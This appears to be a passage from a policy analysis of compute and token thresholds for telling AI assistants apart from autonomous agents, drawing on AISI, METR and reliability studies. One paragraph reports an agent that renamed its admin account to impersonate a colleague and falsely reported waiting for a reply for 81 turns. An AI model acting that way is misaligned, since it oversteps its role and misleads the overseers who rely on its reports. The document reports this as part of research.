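Reinforcement learning explains much of the gap. A pretrained model may contain the knowledge needed to solve a problem and still give most of its probability to a quick, wrong answer, because people often write such answers. Reinforcement learning makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, so over many problems the model learns to work through intermediate steps, revisit mistakes and use tools. These gains don't require better prediction of ordinary text, and the loss is measured before this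 stage begins.

The comparison is stronger evidence against pretraining loss as a measure of ability than against training compute. A full count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, and developers usually keep their models' totals secret. Part of the gap also comes from the compute used to run the models. Reasoning models such as o3 use many more tokens per answer, and Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that on certain tests they do as well as ordinary models with ten times the training compute.

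The timing of recent progress also suggests that reinforcement learning was important. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous running thread that has continued since, notes that the 2024 acceleration was mainly in OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

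Pretraining still matters, however. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4, while an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a lower loss, 0.225, and a higher score, 186.3. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. The loss then began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

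Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that capability scores did not speed up to match the faster fall in loss. There is therefore no stable rate for converting loss into ability. Some of the acceleration may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz says Ord suspects this, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to measure with.

Further gains may not require better pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a developer could turn a model that people use as an assistant into a much better agent, and the compute needed would depend on the reinforcement learning rather than on the original pretraining run.

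### How fast a fixed threshold ages

To work out how much training compute still contributes, researchers have to separate it from improvements in method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 179 models and 38 tests. They first gave each model a single capability number and each test a difficulty number, chosen so that the difference between the two predicted the model's score. They then related capability to compute:

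- capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation use the same method and differ mainly in scale. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

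At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train one year would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. To keep covering the same level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold about every 15 months. Anthropic has urged regulators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the sixfold estimate, that change would offset only about 15 months of falling compute requirements.

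The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama generations give different values of k. Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain anywhere from 1x (no gain) to 50x. At 50x, the compute needed for the same ability would fall tenfold about every seven months, and a fixed threshold would become outdated at that rate. The rate may also depend on scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore become outdated faster than one of 10²³ FLOP.

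Ho and colleagues also found that their capability number accounted for about 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Models that do well on general tests thus tend to be able to complete long tasks, which makes it less likely that agent work depends on a separate ability with its own compute requirement. By their formula, o3's time horizon should be nearly five times GPT-4.5's.

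Together, the two formulas imply that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about four times as long if the method stays the same, and that a year of better methods makes it about three times as long with no extra compute. Both figures are rough because they combine two uncertain fits. If a regulator chose a compute threshold that kept models to one-hour tasks, a model trained just below it a year later could do three-hour tasks, and one trained two years later could do nine-hour tasks, which is more than a full working day. Training compute still helps predict which of today's models can do long tasks, but models below a fixed threshold would soon be able to do them too.

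Open-weight models went through a similar change in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released that January, used a base model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting the reinforcement learning. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot built for long sequences of tool use and released that November, had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.3 and K2 Thinking at 145.1, with uncertainty ranges that do not overlap. K2 Thinking was clearly better than R1, which was released less than ten months earlier, and used slightly less pretraining compute. Both pretraining runs used about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

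### Secret totals, distillation and release dates

These comparisons all depend on numbers that developers seldom publish. Ruiloba Portilla warns that estimates for closed models are uncertain enough to change the exchange rate between training and inference. Nesov's reply to backslashN shows how large the errors can be. Nesov had estimated the Claude Opus 4 generation at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but concluded after Kaplan's disclosure that some of those models probably took less than 10²⁶. An error of a factor of three is half an order of magnitude, and the exchange rates are only about one order. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but Anthropic can't see their totals either.

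A model's own total may also leave out compute that contributed to it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability, though its own training run may use relatively little compute. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of yearly gains. Nesov guesses that one recent Opus model may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, a Claude model below 10²⁶ FLOP might exist only because Anthropic had trained one above it, and a threshold at 10²⁶ would still have applied when Anthropic trained the larger model. But a company that distilled a rival's model would not have trained the larger one itself.

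Release date is the most serious confounder in these comparisons. Newer models tend to have more training compute than older ones, but they also have better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Forecasters can therefore start from either compute or release date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which compares six ways of predicting agents' test scores. If the more heavily trained models in Ruiloba Portilla's bands are also newer on average, better methods account for part of their lead. The match between general ability and time horizon may also be partly due to release date, since both have risen year after year.

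Comparing models that one developer released together avoids much of this problem. The two gpt-oss models meet that condition and were tested on tool use. But one used nine times as much training compute as the other, and a comparison of only two models can't show where in that range, if anywhere, a model becomes reliable enough to work alone.

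## Controlled tests of agents with different budgets and task lengths

Experiments can avoid the problem of release dates by using the same model throughout and changing only its token budget or the task length. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran such experiments in 2026 with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per run. Other researchers measured how reliably agents complete long tasks and whether they correct their own mistakes.

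### How the budget experiments worked

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave the same five tests to three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models had a computer to work on in TerminalBench (jobs at a command line), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench require only answers, which is closer to what an assistant does. The study also used AISI's earlier cyber data, most of it from 71 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The data also included The Last Ones, a much longer simulated attack with 32 milestones.

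On the five main tests, each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. When a run's record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if the model kept giving the same one. After each submission, the test reported whether the answer was right in half the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the other half.

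One long run also gives a result for every smaller budget. A run that first succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at 10 million and a success at 15 million. But a run counts as a success if any of its answers was right, while a real user without feedback would have to guess which one was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then replaced them with worse ones.

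### What a larger budget adds

| Test | Usual published budget (tokens per run) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
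| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two software tests rose little because the table counts gains only from the upper end of the usual budget range, which was already large for these tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

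On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. The benchmark consists of health conversations, and a grader scores the models' replies against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge, the grader missed further improvements, or the setup was poorly suited to the test.

On the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the exercises were solved only in runs of more than 10 million tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

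AISI also compared how long tasks take humans with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete them, using 78 cyber exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long takes about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI roughly estimates that a task that takes a human a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions.

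The guide is inconsistent with the exponents. A working week has 2,400 minutes, so exponents of 0.7 to 1.0 imply that a week's task needs between 230 and 2,400 times the tokens of a minute's task. The guide's increase from thousands to billions of tokens is a factor of about a million, which would require an exponent near 1.8. AISI describes the work behind both as forthcoming. The Last Ones fits the exponents better. If an hour's task takes 1 million tokens, the exponents imply 8 to 20 million for a 20-hour task, not far below the 30 million it needed. But a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, to do work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A week's task may therefore need anything from tens of millions of tokens to a billion.

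Long tasks need the most tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first and makes an agent look less capable than it is. AISI's earlier cyber tests allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the limit to 50 million increased one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and AISI's estimate for the frontier as a whole from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a lack of tokens had been the only obstacle, a budget 20 times larger should have made the horizon at least 20 times longer, because the tokens a task needs grow no faster than the time a human needs to do it. The frontier estimate became only about seven times longer, so some of the longer tasks were beyond the models.

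This matters for training thresholds if they are used to select models for closer testing, as Heim and Koessler propose. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have missed most of what the selected model could do. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets, and a law could require developers to do the same.

### Tokens converted into operations

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A million tokens take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 11 minutes on one A100 chip at its full rated speed. A billion tokens take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about a week on the same chip, which is 1/50,000 of the compute in a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

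These are upper estimates, because an agent's token count includes the same text many times. Suppose an agent calls its model 100 times, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the job. Each call takes the whole record as input, so the calls total about 5 million input tokens, although the record never exceeds 100,000. Providers usually cache the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so they don't have to compute them again. With perfect caching, the agent uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP instead of 10¹⁸. Comparing each new token with the long record before it raises this figure, but by far less than a factor of fifty. A cap counted in tokens would also restrict an agent that works in many short steps more than one that works in a few long ones, even if both used the same compute.

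AISI's larger budget of 50 million tokens takes at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per task. On the cyber exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 4.5 for every tenfold increase in tokens. The formulas of Ho and colleagues suggested a factor of about four for every tenfold increase in training compute. The two figures come from different tasks and success rates, so they may be close only by coincidence, but the two increases require very different amounts of compute. Increasing a training run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP takes an extra 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to give more than 9 million tasks the larger token budget. An attacker with a few dozen targets would therefore need far less compute to raise the token budget than to scale up training.

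But a developer can't keep using more tokens in place of better training. Newer models gained more from the larger token budget than older ones did, so some of what AISI measured was an effect of better training that appeared only with the larger budget.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A horizon at 50% success is a poor guide to what an agent can do unattended. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks that ranged from choices that take a person a second to projects that take 30 hours. They found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With the constant failure rate in Ord's first model, they would be about three times shorter. The wider gap fits Hamilton's curve with k between about 0.63 and 0.82, within the range Hamilton found for the leading models.

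The gap hasn't closed since then, as the estimates that METR published up to May 2026 show.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 4 |
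| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. A programmer who checks the result and can try again might well prefer Opus, while a firm that wants to leave the agent alone might prefer Gemini. A regulator who ranked models by a single horizon could therefore get the order wrong for one of the two uses. (AISI's 14 hours at 80% is not comparable with these figures, because it covers only narrow cyber tasks.)

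Faisal, citing the news site The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that have since reached time horizons of about a working week. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also included some open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

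All these horizons depend on how long people took to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them without treating the human times as exact. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in the team's own software as the people who maintained it. The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. So a "one-hour task" for an agent may take someone who knows the job only a few minutes, and a threshold based on a particular horizon would carry this uncertainty.

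### Whether agents do the same thing twice

A success rate also leaves out much of what matters when an agent works unsupervised. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and developed twelve metrics for them. They used two tests to measure 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

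Consistency, the first dimension, is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. Each model attempted each task five times, and agents that could do a task often failed at least one of the attempts. Robustness is how well agents perform when conditions change. Most models coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but many still did worse when the instructions were rephrased. Predictability depends on an agent's stated confidence, which had become more accurate overall. On GAIA, however, it had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. Safety here means breaking few rules and doing little damage when breaking them. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and their most common violation was still making wrong charges and refunds.

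Across models released over 24 months, the overall score, which excludes safety, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This seems to weaken the case for a training threshold between assistants and agents, because it suggests that more compute doesn't make models more consistent.

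The metric explains part of this, though. For a task that succeeds with frequency p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A small model can therefore be very consistent because it fails many tasks every time. As it improves, it starts to succeed at some of those tasks some of the time, so its consistency falls even though it has become more useful.

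A result from an older version of τ-bench shows how much failures can concentrate in particular tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a success rate for GPT-4o on retail tasks of 61% for single attempts and 25% for eight successes in a row. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, eight in a row would have happened only 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. An operator who could identify the dependable tasks might safely let it do those unsupervised.

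Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person catches the failures, but unacceptable without supervision. That is a reason to treat the two uses differently, but a minimum reliability score would address the difference more directly than a compute limit.

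### Whether the risk of failure rises during a run

METR's data suggested that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, but some experiments in 2026 suggested the opposite. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models through 10,664 attempts at artificial tasks with an exactly known number of steps. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with 2 or 4 links, but only 67% of the time with 8 and 27% with 16. If the first half of a 16-link chain is as hard as an 8-link chain, the agent got through the first eight links 67% of the time and, when it did, finished the next eight only 40% of the time. The percentages look like the results of about 15 attempts each, so the difference is uncertain.

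Mittal also found that accuracy per step across the long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fall may reflect old errors carried forward rather than a growing tendency to make new ones. An agent with a wrong account balance at step five will usually have a wrong balance at step six, even if it does the new sum correctly. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate described the results better than the alternatives Mittal tried.

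These results are consistent with METR's. As Ord pointed out, a mixture of easy and hard tasks like METR's can by itself make the average failure rate fall. Mittal's tasks avoid this effect because their steps are nearly identical, and the failure rate stays level or rises. That supports the less comforting explanation of METR's curve, in which tasks differ in difficulty and agents seldom recover from errors. However, the models Mittal tested were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones may recover better.

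How much scores fall on longer tasks depends on the kind of work too. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Human time is again an unreliable guide to how hard a task is for an agent, because merging a large set of documents can take a person hours without requiring the agent to make many decisions that depend on earlier ones.

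Saving tokens can make long runs worse. When Mittal shortened the history a model could see, success fell more steeply as the number of steps grew. In Khanal and colleagues' long tasks, adding a memory system didn't help, and several models did worse with it. A developer who trimmed an agent's record to meet a token cap might end up with a less reliable agent that still runs unattended.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

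Whether agents recover from mistakes affects all of these estimates, and they made some early progress at this. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs by GPT-4 and by o1, which was released about a year later. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, perhaps because it failed on harder tasks.

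In November, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In the 88 runs from one collection, the fault that led to failure typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only 7. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and continued anyway. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one.

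Wang and colleagues describe an odd case from a simulated software company. An agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. More tokens would only have prolonged the wait, whereas a person checking the log would probably have stopped the agent within minutes.

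The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes agents that fixed a mistake and then succeeded, and it can't show how often agents recover. Even in the failed runs, agents sometimes fixed one error before a different one caused the failure. Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers had no second human reading to compare with its annotations. In the cases where they could compare Claude's choice of where the fault began with an earlier human label, the two were within one step of each other 59% of the time.

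Wang and colleagues also asked which safeguards could have addressed each fault. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could have addressed the fault in 74% of runs. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in the plan and the agent would have repeated it. These judgments are based on the logs, and nobody has yet rerun the tasks with the safeguards in place.

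### A million steps without an error

In late 2025, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

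The system made every move in the game correctly. For each move, it made fresh calls to the model and supplied the current position and a rule for finding the next move, so no single call had to keep track of the whole game. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of any other.

Suppose a model chooses the right move 99.8% of the time. In a single chain, it would make its first mistake after an average of about 500 moves. If errors in separate calls are independent, the probability that a wrong move gets three votes ahead of the right one is about (0.002/0.998)³, or 8 in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole game falls below 1%. Each move takes about three calls, so roughly tripling the inference compute turns near-certain failure into near-certain success. A training threshold would have to be very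 low to cover a model this small, and a cap on the tokens in each call would make no difference, so only a limit on total tokens for the whole job could prevent this gain.

Open-ended work seldom meets the conditions for this approach. The researchers gave the model a known method for solving the puzzle, while an agent replacing a shop's payment system has to work out the steps itself. Each position on the pegs also contains everything needed to choose the next move. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, and two good designs for a payment system might have hardly a line in common.

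Voting also removes only errors that vary from call to call. If the model misunderstands the task the same way each time, the wrong answer wins. Many of the faults in Wang and colleagues' sample were bad decisions made with adequate information, and the model might well have repeated them in other calls.

### Training, inference and checking compared

McFadyen and colleagues separated the progress between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve in at least two runs, how often it solved those tasks, and how many tokens it used. Later models solved more tasks on all six tests in this analysis, solved them more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. The five main tests kept the harness, instructions and budgets the same, so most of the improvement there must have come from how the developers trained the models. The study can't separate the effect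 of more training compute from that of better methods. Mittal found only a weak correlation (0.36) between the size of open models and their reliability per step.

The benefit of extra inference depends heavily on whether the model gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it was not. On TerminalBench, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An agent at a command line can already check its work by running its program. Without such a check, extra budget often goes unused. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 8% because it ran out of tokens.

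On HealthBench, a single long run reached the study's pass mark on 50% of the questions. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget over ten shorter runs and counted only the best answer, this rose to 78%. A good checker would therefore be useful, because the models could often produce a better answer but could not tell which one it was. A doctor who read all ten might be able to, and that would be assistive use. A small pilot suggests that another language model can choose well on some tests, but the paper doesn't claim this for medicine in particular.

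A token cap would therefore affect some agents much more than others. At 80% reliability, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task would have restricted the best models to cyber tasks of about 2 hours instead of 14, while a HealthBench conversation would use a small fraction of that limit. The cap would also restrict some assistive use. Humanity's Last Exam consists of hard questions answered without tools or actions, and a person can read each answer before using it, yet some models were still improving on it at 5 million tokens.

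## Measurements of the compute and chips that assistants and agents use

AISI's experiments show how many tokens an agent can put to use when a tester allows it. Measurements of how many tokens agents use in ordinary work, and of how many chips that takes, are patchier. Many come from companies that sell models or chips.

### One repair job and one chat request

The hardware benchmark AA-AgentPerf provides some of the most detailed public data on the load that agents place on chips. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the company had three open-weight models fix reported problems in public software projects and recorded their inputs, outputs and actions. Testers then replay the recordings on a chip maker's hardware, simulating many agents working at once.

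A sample of 500 recordings of repair jobs contains 18,997 requests to the model, or 38 per job. The average request has about 27,000 tokens of input, most of it the record of the job so far. Each job therefore uses about a million input tokens, about 500 times as many as a chat request of 2,000 tokens.

Caching makes the difference in computation much smaller. If the record starts at 5,000 tokens, the low end of the range in the data, and grows steadily, it must end at about 49,000 to average 27,000. With perfect caching, the chip processes each of those 49,000 tokens once. On the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, this processing takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or half a minute on an A100 chip at full speed. The chat request takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the repair uses about 25 times as much compute.

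But keeping the old text ready takes memory. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, points out that agents' long records fill the fast memory attached to the processor. Operators have to move some records to slower memory or disks, and send each request to a machine that already holds the relevant record. Single-turn chat has no such history to reuse. Agents therefore differ from assistants more in how much memory they need than in how much arithmetic they require.

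Long records also take more processing on some models than on others. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a test from September 2026 in which the wait for the first token grew with the square of the input length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A regulator converting an agent's tokens into FLOP would probably need a different formula for each model.

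The available compute figures for groups of agents are in dollars. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic gave to nine agents working in parallel. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The work took 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. The $18,000 may cover the experiments as well as the agents' own tokens, so it can't be converted into tokens per agent.

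### A day's use

Suppose a person makes 20 chat requests a day of 2,000 tokens each, or 40,000 tokens in total. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second all day produces 4.3 million, about 108 times as many. The model and the chips can be the same in both cases.

Few agents write all day, though. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents there worked 6 hours for every hour employees worked, or 240 agent-hours per employee in a 40-hour week. The table uses these figures, averaged over seven days, in place of the illustration's inputs.

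| Use | Tokens a day | Multiple of the chat user |
|---|---|---|
| Person making 20 chat requests | 40,000 | 1 |
| Claude Code user, 20 hours a week at 50 tokens a second | 514,000 | 13 |
| One agent all day at 30 tokens a second | 2.6 million | 65 |
| One agent all day at 50 tokens a second | 4.3 million | 108 |
| Anthropic employee's agents, 240 hours a week at 50 tokens a second | 6.2 million | 154 |

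These figures are upper estimates of how much the agents write, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tests, tools and people. The figures exclude text that agents reread. The table's largest figure is for interactive agents, which someone is at least nominally directing, so heavy use does not by itself mean that nobody is involved.

The multiples are also changing quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices an outside customer would pay, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). At that rate, their use would grow eightfold in three months.

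Nvidia reports AA-AgentPerf results in which one megawatt supported 61,400 simultaneous agents on its recent GB300 chips and 2,600 on the older H200. The agents used an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and at least three-quarters of requests got 30 tokens a second or more. That is 16 watts per agent on the GB300 and 385 on the H200, or 0.39 and 9.2 kilowatt-hours a day. Total energy use would be higher, because Artificial Analysis measures only the power drawn by the processors and their memory, not by cooling or the rest of the server.

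Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. Twenty such requests use 4.8 watt-hours. An agent running all day would use about 80 times that on GB300 chips and 1,900 times that on H200s. These ratios are rough because the models differ and Google counted more of the overhead. But the chip's generation clearly makes a large difference, and a limit on an agent's electricity would become looser with each new generation.

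### Time between interventions

Claude Code typically runs for 45 seconds between stops. In that time, an agent writing 50 tokens a second would produce at most 2,250 tokens, about the size of one chat request in the illustration. One stretch in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes, and in 45 minutes the same agent would produce up to 135,000 tokens. So even in a product built for agents, most unattended stretches are short, and a cap on tokens per stretch would affect very few of them.

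In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic warns against comparing these running times with METR's horizons, which are measured in human working time and come from tests where nobody interrupts the agent.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs the product. For customers who build their own agents on its models, the study analysed individual tool calls and could not link them into sessions. These customers may run agents for much longer, but the study could not measure this.

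Even when an agent stops often, people may not have read its output. A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 5.5 tokens a second, a ninth of the agent's speed in the illustration. In eight hours of continuous reading, that person would cover 160,000 tokens, less than a third of the Claude Code user's daily total in the table. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees instead spend time building and monitoring tools that show them what the agents are doing.

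Token volume therefore helps somewhat to distinguish assistance from autonomy. Above a certain volume, one person can't check everything, whatever the product's settings, though a programmer can still check a great deal of code by running good tests. A low volume isn't evidence that checking took place, because a person may approve a short email without reading it.

### How laboratories divide their compute

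In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for tracking AI development: how much AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions on the company's systems, and how the company allocates its compute. The proposal came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that oversight matters more as agents start to delegate dozens of tasks to subagents. Anthropic regards compute as one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

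Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and safety work about 6%.

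The 26% is a share of work and the 12% is a share of compute, and they may be based on different definitions of AI-led research. If the definitions match, the research that Claude leads uses less than half as much compute as its share of the work would suggest, perhaps because people still direct the largest experiments. In that case, a regulator who used compute to estimate how much of a laboratory's research was autonomous would underestimate the amount. The compute figures cover only one week at one company. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if developers coordinate on slowing down, and it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to verify them.

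### How much of the world's compute the frontier laboratories use

Frontier laboratories, including the frontier divisions of Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15%, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%.

Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. Its estimate for OpenAI converts the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power that the company disclosed into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The world total is less certain because it depends on how long chips take to install after they are sold. A three-month delay implies 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and a six-month delay implies about 12 million. The estimates leave out the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to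 sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add around 25% to OpenAI's figure.

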